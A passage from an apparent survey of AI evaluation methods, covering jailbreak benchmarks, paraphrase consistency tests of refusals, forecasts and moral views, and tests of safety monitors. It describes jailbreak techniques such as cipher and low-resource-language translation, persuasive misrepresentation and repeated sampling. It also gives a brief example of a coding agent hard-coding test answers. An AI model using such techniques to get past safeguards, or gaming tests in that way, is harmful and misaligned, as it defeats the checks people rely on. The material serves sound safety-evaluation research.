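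Tramèr and colleagues could show an altered digit to forty people and ask what it was. To check a corner of a region in embedding space, a tester would first have to search for prompts whose embeddings are close to it, then ask raters whether those prompts are harmful. If the search found nothing, there might be no such prompts, or the search might have been too weak to find them.

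## Jailbreak benchmarks and the preservation of intent

Jailbreak testers start with a harmful request and look for wordings that get a model to answer it. The wording may change completely, but the request has to stay the same, or the tester learns nothing from the answer about the original. In this setting, preserving meaning therefore means preserving intent.

Many benchmarks check this by looking at the reply instead of the rewrite. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, fix a harmful behaviour y and define the attack success rate as

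ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y), summed over the attacker's N prompts,

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to prompt xᵢ, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier compares the reply with y and not with xᵢ, so the prompt can take any form. If an attack garbles a request for a poison into a request for a cake, the resulting recipe doesn't count as a success.

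If a transformation removes the harmful request from a prompt, the model's harmless reply is still counted as safe. Suppose only 60% of an attack's prompts still carry the original request, and the model answers half of those. The reported success rate is 30% instead of 50%, which makes the model look safer than it is. Checking the replies keeps false jailbreaks out of the count but doesn't show how many prompts preserved the original request.

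### Translation, paraphrase and fiction

A correct translation has the same meaning as the original request to someone who reads both languages, but the model being tested may not understand both. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to translate 440 requests and recorded how often models gave substantial help. In Malayalam, Google's Gemma 7B helped with 73% of the requests, up from 18% in English, while Mistral 7B's rate fell from 67% to 9%. Mistral's drop probably doesn't reflect greater caution, since Xie and colleagues say that the model struggles with languages that have little training data.

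The same problem is clearer with ciphers. Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, preserves the whole request, because anyone can decode it exactly. Yet each of the eight models helped with at most 1% of the Atbash requests. Most models failed to understand the encoded requests and often wrote nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal.

A paraphrase is easier for the model to read but can lose the detail that made the request harmful. For example, if a paraphrase of a question about getting into a locked house drops "without the owner noticing", the model can answer it well by giving a locksmith's phone number.

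Fictional framings, hypothetical framings and persuasive rewrites usually keep the information requested and change the stated purpose. Persuasive rewrites add a reason to comply. When the rewrites used misrepresentation, GPT-4o helped with 95% of the SORRY-Bench requests, up from 30%. An attacker's intent is the same in every version, but the model can't distinguish an attacker from a novelist or an honest professional who sends the same text.

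How much a change in framing matters depends on the original request. SORRY-Bench includes requests to draft a lease and to lower high blood pressure quickly, which a model could appropriately answer if the user had a plausible reason. Mazeika and colleagues tried to remove such cases from HarmBench, such as writing encryption functions, which both security developers and ransomware authors need. Few people would want a model to comply with the remaining requests whatever the stated reason, so putting one in a story does little to justify supplying usable instructions. If the model writes a scene with no usable instructions, it hasn't answered the original request.

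### 370 requests in five wordings

In an August 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues checked the rewrites as well as the replies. Their 370 requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests. The requests covered physical harm, cyber abuse, and fraud or deception (100 each), and violent wrongdoing (70).

Zhou and colleagues prepared every rewrite in advance and sent the same text to all five models. Earlier studies had often asked the model under test to translate or reword the request, so their results depended on the model's skill at rewording as well as its safety. Models trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to reword them. The researchers therefore used machine translation and fixed rules to produce the paraphrases, the Chinese translations and the mixtures of Chinese and English. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, only for the indirect questions,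 with instructions meant to stop it from refusing.

For the back-translated paraphrases, a program used Google Translate with Japanese as the intermediate language, then Finnish, Arabic and four others if needed, and kept the first result whose similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88. The measure of similarity was

2M / T,

where M is the number of characters in matching runs and T is the total number of characters in both texts. This ensures that the wording has changed by a moderate amount, but it says little about meaning. Compared with "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?", the paraphrase "What removes a red wine stain from white cloth?" scores 0.51. The opposite question, "How can I put red wine on a white shirt?", scores 0.82, so both would pass.

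A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared each rewrite with its original. It rated the intent as preserved in 94.1% of the mixed-language versions, 93.8% of the translations, 91.9% of the paraphrases and 82.4% of the indirect questions, which sometimes softened a request into an abstract question. The same model judged whether the replies were unsafe. A human annotator checked a sample of those verdicts but not the ratings of intent, so the 82.4% is approximate, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

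| Model | Unsafe in original wording | Unsafe in at least one of five wordings | Safe in original, unsafe in another | Harmless prompts answered in original, refused in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

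Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests drew a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in another. No single wording was the most dangerous for every model. Only one of 20 comparisons between a type of rewrite and the original showed a statistically significant increase in unsafe replies. In that comparison, translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 7.6% to 13.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe replies to each type of rewrite than to the originals. However, its total nearly doubled when counting every request that drew an unsafe reply in at least one wording, because different requests failed in different wordings.

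Some rewrites that looked safer were no longer harmful requests. Asking questions indirectly cut DeepSeek-V3's unsafe replies from 18.9% to 6.8%, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions kept their original intent. If all the remaining unsafe replies were to those questions, the rate for that group would be 8.3%. Lost intent therefore explains only a small part of the fall, unless most of the questions that lost it were ones DeepSeek-V3 had answered unsafely in their original form.

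Excluding rewrites judged to have lost their intent lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 27.8% to 25.9%, a difference of about seven requests. The totals for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 don't change. If the judge's ratings of intent are roughly right, lost intent can't explain most of the new failures.

Even the exclusion of the seven requests is debatable. The judge had compared each reply with its original request and found that it would help someone carry out that request, although the rewrite no longer asked for such help. A developer trying to keep dangerous information from users would count those replies as failures, while a tester who wants to know whether wording alone changes the model's decision would leave them out.

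Random variation could also explain the new failures, so Zhou and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 the original wording five times, with the temperature set to zero as in the main experiment. The repeats produced no new unsafe replies on the 370 requests, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording. They didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap between the original wording and all five combined.

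The table's last column shows a control using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. Rewording caused new refusals about as often as new unsafe replies, which suggests that rewording makes models less consistent in general, not just less safe. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the harmless and harmful prompts covered different topics.

On average, testing one randomly chosen wording found 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five wordings, and testing three found 85%. These shares apply to this set of wordings, most of which relied on the same translation tools. The researchers cut replies off at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful details. All five models are now out of date, so the rates don't describe current systems.

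### The unchanged request as a baseline

An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got replies that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, gives a judge model the original request and the reply, and computes

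score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An incoherent reply scores about as low as a refusal.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much jailbreak results depend on the scoring method. It tested eight attacks on three small models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. The paper compared three scoring methods. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any reply lacked the usual refusal phrases. The other two methods used a trained classifier and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the StrongREJECT instructions.

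In a separate experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each. They used a temperature of 0.8, which adds some randomness to word choice and is the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally.

| How the replies were judged | Translated requests, three models | Unchanged requests, Llama 2, one attempt | Unchanged requests, Llama 2, 100 attempts |
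|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.7% | 0% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the classifier, and the least successful according to Qwen3-30B. The researchers read one selected Vicuna reply for each of the 50 requests, and 31 of the replies only translated the request back into English. The translated request may have kept its intent for a Zulu speaker, but Vicuna seems to have treated it as text to translate.

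The translation result looks even weaker when compared with the unchanged requests. On a single attempt, Vicuna answered 24% of the unchanged requests and 6% of the translated ones, as judged by Qwen3-30B. The gradient-based attack GCG scored 34% on Vicuna, only 10 percentage points higher than using no attack.

The baseline also needs the same number of attempts as the attack. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

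1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. One rewriting attack in the study used up to 25 replies per request, so part of its success may come from asking repeatedly. In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues limited this attack and a science-fiction template to five replies each. The rewriting attack had led by 64% to 32% when the template got only one reply, but under the new limit the template led by 66% to 16%. The limit also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

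Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, has about a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100. Some of the replies that keyword matching counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. From an informal reading, one researcher estimated that the true success rate in the 100-attempt experiment was about 42%, close to Qwen3-30B's 50% and far above the 0% from a single attempt.

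Zhou and colleagues found no new failures when they repeated the original requests, but they tested at a temperature of zero, so the result may not hold at ordinary settings. If a model had a 1% chance of giving an unsafe reply on each attempt, about 4% of requests would draw a safe reply first and at least one unsafe reply in the next four attempts. That is not far below the 5.4% that Zhou and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash across four rewrites. A tester who samples replies at random needs to repeat the original request as many times as there are rewrites.

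Researchers can measure how much a perturbation itself worsens a model's answers by testing it on models or questions where refusal isn't an issue. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, and on GPT-4o using 171 harmless exam questions. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers in both tests. A low score after a perturbation may therefore mean that the perturbation worsened the model's answer, not that the model recognised the harmful request and refused.

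### Reconstructing the request from the reply

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, another paper from October, propose working backwards from the reply to check that the model answered the original request:

1. A language model that sees only the reply writes the request that its content would answer. It leaves out anything that the reply merely repeats or refuses to provide. If nothing is left, the attack has failed.
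2. A language model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for a different action, outcome or piece of information.
3. For each decoy, a language model receives the original request, the reconstruction and the decoy. It decides whether the reconstruction or the decoy asks for the same thing as the original, or whether neither does.
4. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons.

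If a reply to the wine question recommends salt and cold water, the reconstructed request might be "Explain how to remove a red wine stain from fabric". A decoy might ask how to dye a shirt with wine. A reply that only translates the question should leave nothing to reconstruct, so it would not count as an answer.

The comparison instructions state explicitly what counts as the same request. The model must ignore who is asking, the setting, any role-play and the claimed motive, unless they change the action or outcome. Reversing the aim, such as from causing harm to preventing it, makes a different request. The rule is less clear about fiction. It treats role-play as irrelevant, but the model must also choose "neither" if both candidates are fictional and the original asks for the harmful act itself. A story containing usable instructions could fall under either part.

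Davis and colleagues tested the method with three small judge models on replies that people had labelled. On the HarmBench replies, it wrongly counted 5% to 9% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful, depending on the judge model, and missed 29% to 61% of the successful ones. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for asking the same models directly whether the reply complied.

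The missed successes follow from the design, because a good answer may reveal little about the question. "Dab it with salt and cold water" could be advice about several kinds of stain. Let r be the share of replies from which the original request can be recovered, and φ the true success rate. Suppose that the request is unrecoverable from at most a share α of the successful replies, and recoverable from at most a share β of the others. Davis and colleagues prove that

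(r − β) / (1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ r / (1 − α).

In their tests on SORRY-Bench replies, α averaged about 0.40 for substantive answers, and β was at most 0.06 for any type of unsuccessful reply. With those values, if the request were recovered from 40% of replies, the true success rate could be between 36% and 67%. The method is better at confirming that an attack worked than at showing that a model is safe.

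Reconstruction also made the results depend less on the choice of judge model. For I-GCG, a variant of GCG, the success rate ranged from 6% to 88% when the researchers asked each judge directly, and from 36% to 48% with reconstruction. The judge models also guided the attack, so these figures come from separate runs and don't measure disagreement over identical replies.

### What three benchmarks count as the same request

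HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT all judge replies against the original request or behaviour. They differ in which rewrites they permit and in what the model has to provide.

| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | 510 harmful behaviours | 440 requests | 313 forbidden requests |
| Permitted rewrites | Any prompt | 20 listed kinds | Any prompt |
| What counts as success | Showing the behaviour or clearly attempting it | Substantial content that directly helps with the request | A graded score for a specific, convincing answer |

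SORRY-Bench lists its rewrites, so readers can disregard the results for any kind they don't think preserves the request, such as the five persuasion techniques. GPT-4 wrote the rewrites for those techniques and for the six changes of style, and Xie and colleagues describe no separate check that each one kept the intent of the original request. Some replies to persuasive prompts looked helpful but didn't resolve the original request, and Xie and colleagues labelled these as refusals. If GPT-4 had softened the request while rewriting it, that label would make the model look safer than it was.

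To test whether their classifier could tell one harmful request from another, Mazeika and colleagues gave it replies to unrelated harmful behaviours. A good classifier should reject these replies, however dangerous, because they don't answer the request under test.

The benchmarks also differ on replies that address the right request badly. HarmBench counts a malicious program as a success even if its code doesn't work, since it aims to measure the model's willingness separately from its ability. Souly and colleagues give partial credit according to how specific and convincing the reply is, so confident but false instructions could still score well. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) is stricter and requires a reply to be relevant to the original harmful intent, factually correct, in the right order and complete enough to use. It presents this standard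 as an addition to tests of refusal, since a model that offers useless instructions for a weapon has still failed to refuse.

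## Consistency tests of refusals, answers and values

A tester usually knows that a model should refuse a harmful request, but the right answer to a difficult chess position, a forecasting question or a moral dilemma may be unknown. The tester can still require the same answer to equivalent questions, because a model that gives different answers must be wrong at least once.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes this form of metamorphic testing for systems that outperform people. The argument holds only if a correct answer exists and the relation between the inputs guarantees the stated relation between their correct answers. Both conditions are met in chess, but a reworded moral question may meet neither.

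### Chess positions and forecasts

A chess position has the same value as its mirror image if mirroring turns every legal move into a legal move and every checkmate into a checkmate. The two games then match move for move, so best play ends the same way in both. When neither side has pawns or can castle, any rotation or reflection of the board meets this condition.

Pawns break the equivalence because they move in only one direction. A white pawn on the seventh row is one step from becoming a queen, but flipping the board top to bottom puts it back on its starting row. A left-right mirror preserves the pawns' direction but moves the king from the fifth column to the fourth, where it can't castle. The top-to-bottom flip works for every position if the tester also swaps the colours, the castling rights and the player to move.

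Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person and scores positions from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns and applied seven rotations and reflections to each. The score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. They also swapped the colours in 400,000 positions from a database of games, and the score changed by more than 0.25 in only 0.01% of them. The first test was harder because it counted the largest of several differences and used positions that rarely occur in master games. In both tests, the transformed position is exactly equivalent to the original, so every large difference is an error by the engine.

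Forecasts also allow an exact check, because the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must sum to one. Fluri and colleagues pair "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" with a question about "less than or equal to half". Without "or equal to", the pair would leave out an even split of the 100 senators, and a coherent forecaster's two answers could sum to less than one.

The table shows how often OpenAI's models violated three checks by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows GPT-4's results when prompted to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

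| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to one | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The paraphrase check depends on someone's judgement of whether two questions mean the same thing. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases of each question and the researchers removed the invalid ones, but they acknowledge that some of the remaining paraphrases may describe different events. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations.

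The special prompt helped with the check it targeted but not with the others, although the increases in the last column are only five questions each. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes all three checks, so passing them doesn't make a forecaster good.

### ParaGuard

Refusal tests have no exact equivalence like that between a board and its rotation, so testers compare responses to paraphrases. An overall refusal rate can't show whether a model treats paraphrases alike. Suppose two models each receive 600 harmless requests, each worded six ways, and refuse a sixth of the prompts. The first model refuses all six versions of 100 requests, so it is consistent on every request, while the second refuses one version of each request, so it is inconsistent on all 600.

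Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a collection called ParaGuard to detect this kind of difference. They sampled 2,000 prompts from three existing benchmarks of false refusals, which contain harmless requests that can look harmful. For each one they generated five variants by rewording it, changing its tone, or making its keywords softer or harsher. Each variant then had to pass three automatic tests:

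- Its embedding had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's, which the researchers treat as showing that the intent is the same.
- Its characters could overlap with the original's by no more than 0.90, to exclude trivial edits.
- Three classifiers had to give it a combined risk score between 0.30 and 0.70.

Anonto and colleagues report no human check that the intent was preserved. A similarity cutoff of 0.60 is weak evidence of that, and in the system Frias audited, the same cutoff accepted all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed. Harsher keywords are a particular risk. A similarity threshold might well accept "How do I poison the pigeons on my roof?" as a rewording of "How do I keep pigeons off my roof?", though they are different requests.

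Each model received 10,724 prompts, and a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't". For every refused prompt r, a program found the five most similar accepted prompts and gave each accepted prompt a the score

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift measures the distance between the two prompts' token embeddings. Probability shift measures the difference in the probability the model assigned to each token, and perplexity contrast compares how poorly the model predicted each prompt overall. The refusal's Confusion Index is the average of the five scores. The Confusion Rate is the share of refusals with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

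| Model | Prompts refused | Average Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts (499 and 500), but about 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as severely confused, compared with 2 of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that refusal rates do not show how consistently a model refuses.

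Much of this contrast comes from where the cutoff was set. The two models' average indexes differ by only 0.067, but the cutoff of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's. With a cutoff of 0.60, nearly all refusals from both models would probably count as confused. The researchers chose the cutoff and the weights by trying many settings.

The index also doesn't count contradictions. The five accepted prompts can be versions of other requests, so a refused prompt gets a score even if the model refused every version of that request. Under the published formula, a refused prompt scores lowest when the accepted prompts are almost identical to it, even though that would be the clearest contradiction.

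In a breakdown for Mistral 7B, the highest Confusion Rate, 64.3%, was for variants that kept much of the original's wording but had relatively low similarity in meaning. Anonto and colleagues themselves describe this group as showing "semantic drift", so the model may have been right to treat some of these variants differently. The rates for such groups are also based on very few refusals, in this case 9 out of 14.

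A simpler measure would be the share of requests that a model answers in one wording and refuses in another. Zhou and colleagues reported this share for their harmless control prompts.

### Paraphrasing whole benchmarks

Exam questions have an answer key, so testers can check whether rewording them makes a model's answers worse. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of 52,935 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models. On average, models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording, and one did better.

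Lunardi and colleagues inferred from the models' behavior that the paraphrases were valid, and left manual checks for later. They note that the number of different answers rose as they added paraphrases, and that average accuracy was the same on the first paraphrase as on the fifth. Neither fact is good evidence that the paraphrases were valid. Adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers a model has given, so that number would have risen even if every paraphrase had been faulty. Five equally faulty paraphrases would also produce equal accuracy.

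Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may also do better on the original wording because they saw it in training. But the relation they found between a benchmark's age and the fall in scores was not statistically significant.

The results confirm that consistency alone is a poor sign of quality. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), but among larger models the correlation was strongly positive (0.79).

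Romanou and colleagues had people and a judge model check their rewrites, and found that paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy only slightly. The table shows the largest fall in accuracy, in percentage points, that each kind of change caused across six benchmarks.

| Model | Paraphrases | Typos and other word edits | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 |
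| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 | 6.65 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 8.50 | 16.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 | 21.61 |

Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. The question itself stays intact, so faulty rewrites can't explain why quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. The small effect of paraphrasing is harder to interpret because, as Romanou and colleagues point out, a language model may make a question easier by rewording it in more standard language.

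They also tested programming tasks, which their validity check did not cover. When a perturbation split words in the task, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs failed. A split word is harmless in a history question because the model does not have to reuse the text as code.

A single perturbation changed the order of Romanou and colleagues' six open-weight models in 63% of cases, whereas Lunardi and colleagues' rankings hardly moved. Their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was above 0.9, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. The results differ because the 63% counts even a single swap between neighbours, and because Lunardi and colleagues' models ranged in accuracy from 24% to 87%, so most were too far apart to change places. Paraphrased benchmarks are therefore better evidence for the broad order of models than for a narrow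 lead.

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question.

The second part made up about half the total variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares don't measure how often answers change. A model that is right 99% of the time, with its few errors scattered across different questions and wordings, would have nearly all its variance in the second part. Each model also answered each version only once, so random changes in its answers count as effects of wording.

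### Moral and political views

Researchers use the same kind of test to find out whether a model has stable values. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested several models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. The answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

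Individual results can still depend heavily on the wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, to compare models' views across languages. Changing the language moved GPT-3.5 by 2.125 points on the economic scale with the official wording and by −0.031 with a paraphrased version. Between Spanish and English, the official wording produced a reliable negative shift on the economic scale for one of five models, and the paraphrased version did so for four. A study that used only one version could have mistaken an effect of wording for an effect of language.

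Two other studies from 2026 found that paraphrasing made little difference. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, a language model separated the phrases that expressed a value from the neutral background of each clinical case, and only those phrases could be reworded. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their decisions in fewer than 9% of trials on average, regardless of how many words changed. They changed 3% of their decisions when asked the identical question again, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Reversing the values in a case changed decisions far more often, so the models weren't just ignoring the text.

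*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter validity check for dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Two judge models had to confirm separately that a rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. Across 262 accepted pairs, none of the four models tested showed a reliable shift. The paper limits this conclusion to the rewrites it used. In Tang and Qu's work on grammar benchmarks, the items that judges rejected were harder for other models, which suggests another reason for caution.

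Training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training when the order of the options was reversed, and 6.6% of the time after. But it still sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever party that was, almost as often after training (44.0%) as before (45.3%).

Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem. A model may say that it approves of an action and, when asked separately, that it opposes it. Another may answer "no" both times. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas to find out why. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" expresses endorsement, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

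z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 estimates the model's stance, and

b = p₊ − p₋ estimates the pull of the answer format.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time and "yes" to "Do you oppose?" 80% of the time. It endorses the action in 90% of its answers to the first question and 20% of its answers to the second, so b is 0.7 and z is only 0.1.

Huang also varied which answer came first, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a b of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. Its preference for the negative verdict almost disappeared with neutral labels, so the result can't easily be explained by neutrality, even though a neutral person could honestly say "no" both to approving and to opposing something. GPT-5.6-Luna had a b of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative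 verdict by 0.42. It would therefore have passed a simple test with reversed questions, although it was more attached to a verdict than Sonnet was.

Huang found a steadier stance when models rated the actions on numerical scales. Across 24 equivalent forms, a model's stance typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Decisions that models wrote in their own words mostly agreed with those ratings.

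### When wording is evidence

All these tests treat a changed answer as a fault if the two wordings are equivalent. Psychologists long made the same assumption about people, who rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* that such a difference can be rational because a speaker's choice of words is itself evidence.

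Let C be some relevant fact, and suppose that speakers are more likely to choose wording A over wording B when C is true. Bayes' rule then gives

P(C | speaker said A) > P(C | speaker said B).

"Half empty" and "half full" describe the same amount of water, but a speaker's choice between them can indicate whether the glass used to be full or empty. Suppose both histories are equally likely, and speakers say "half empty" 70% of the time if the glass used to be full and 30% of the time if it used to be empty. A listener who hears "half empty" should conclude that there is a 70% chance the glass used to be full. After "half full", the chance is 30%.

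Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, accept the objection that logically equivalent statements support exactly the same conclusions, but reply that the listener also learns which statement the speaker chose. Even when A and B are equivalent, "the speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B". They therefore replace logical equivalence with information equivalence, which holds only if the choice between two wordings reveals nothing relevant to the decision. For example, describing beef as "25% fat" may suggest that it is fattier than usual, which a buyer would want to know.

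Fisher (2020) uses the same cases in *Meaning and framing* to ask where a sentence's meaning ends and inference about the speaker begins. If the hint about what is usual is part of the meaning, the two labels never meant quite the same thing. The inference also depends on trust. In an experiment by Leong (2018), listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from the two wordings when they were competing with the speakers.

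The argument applies even to the forecasting check. People seldom ask whether something will happen unless they think it might, so each question is weak evidence for the event it mentions. A forecaster who takes this into account and is asked separately about an event and its opposite could give probabilities that sum to slightly more than one. But such weak evidence is unlikely to explain differences above 0.2 in more than half of GPT-3.5's pairs.

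The reply is that a stable value should not change in response to such cues. The LessWrong forum post *truthseeking processes tend to be frame invariant* argues that what is true of a thing generally doesn't depend on how someone frames it, so a process that is good at finding the truth should reach the same result under different framings. The same reasoning applies to values when a dilemma already states all the relevant facts. If one person must die to save five, calling the act a "killing" or a "sacrifice" may reveal the speaker's opinion but adds no facts about the case, so a model that changes its verdict is following the speaker's opinion.

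Sher and McKenzie's account works best when the model has to infer something the prompt leaves out, and requests to a chatbot often leave out the user's intent. A harsher wording of a harmless request may come more often from people who mean harm, so refusing only that version can rest on a reasonable inference. Some of the inconsistency that ParaGuard measures could come from such inferences.

The reply is stronger when the change can't plausibly carry relevant information, as with a rotated chessboard or quotation marks around an exam question. The order of "yes" and "no" is a less clear case, since people might list the answer they favour first. But if models were responding to that cue, it should push them in the same direction. In Huang's main yes-or-no test, both Google models leaned towards the answer printed first, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect leaned towards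 the one printed last.

A tester can separate the two explanations by including in the prompt the fact that the wording might imply. If the model is told how much fat ground beef usually contains and still prefers "75% lean" to "25% fat", an inference about what is usual doesn't explain the preference.

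## Tests of safety classifiers and other monitors

Consistency tests and jailbreak benchmarks change the question a model has to answer, while a test of a monitor changes the text the monitor reads, such as a chatbot's reply or a model's written reasoning. The changed text therefore has to preserve whatever shows that the original is harmful or harmless.

Suppose a tester rewrites "I'll be waiting outside your flat tonight with a knife" as "I'll come by your flat tonight". Both messages announce a visit to the same place at the same time, but only the first is a threat. A monitor that flags only the first is right about both, but a tester who treated the messages as paraphrases would record an inconsistency.

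Let h be the fact that the monitor is looking for, and c the context it can see. A rewrite s′ preserves the evidence in s if a well-informed reader would conclude that

P(h | c, s′) = P(h | c, s).

Preserving the label isn't enough, because precise instructions for a crime and a vague outline of it may both be labelled harmful, but the outline gives a monitor less evidence of harm. Preserving the literal content isn't always necessary, since two refusals can give different reasons and both be plainly harmless.

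Sometimes the text is only evidence of harm that happens elsewhere. A coding agent might write, "The tests only try 3 and 5, so I'll hard-code those two answers", and a paraphrase might read, "I'll return the answers for 3 and 5". The agent cheated either way, so the correct label is the same, but a monitor that reads only the paraphrase lacks most of the evidence of cheating.

### Reworded replies

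*Guarding the Meaning* tests two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. These six guard models are monitors that score a chatbot's reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Each receives the user's prompt as well as the reply but is instructed to judge only the reply. A flip occurs when a rewording moves the score across 0.5.

A single small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, reworded the replies, and then judged whether each rewording had the same meaning as the original, regardless of style. The instructions for judging included a warning about negations but nothing about harm.

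The same judge was right about only 64% of the ordinary sentence pairs it accepted. The figure is probably higher for paraphrases, because only a quarter of the ordinary pairs were equivalent. If 80% of Qwen's rewordings were good and the judge made errors at the same rates, about 4% of the accepted ones would be bad. But a reply counts as flipped if any of its rewordings crosses 0.5, and with ten rewordings each, more than a third of the replies would have at least one bad rewording.

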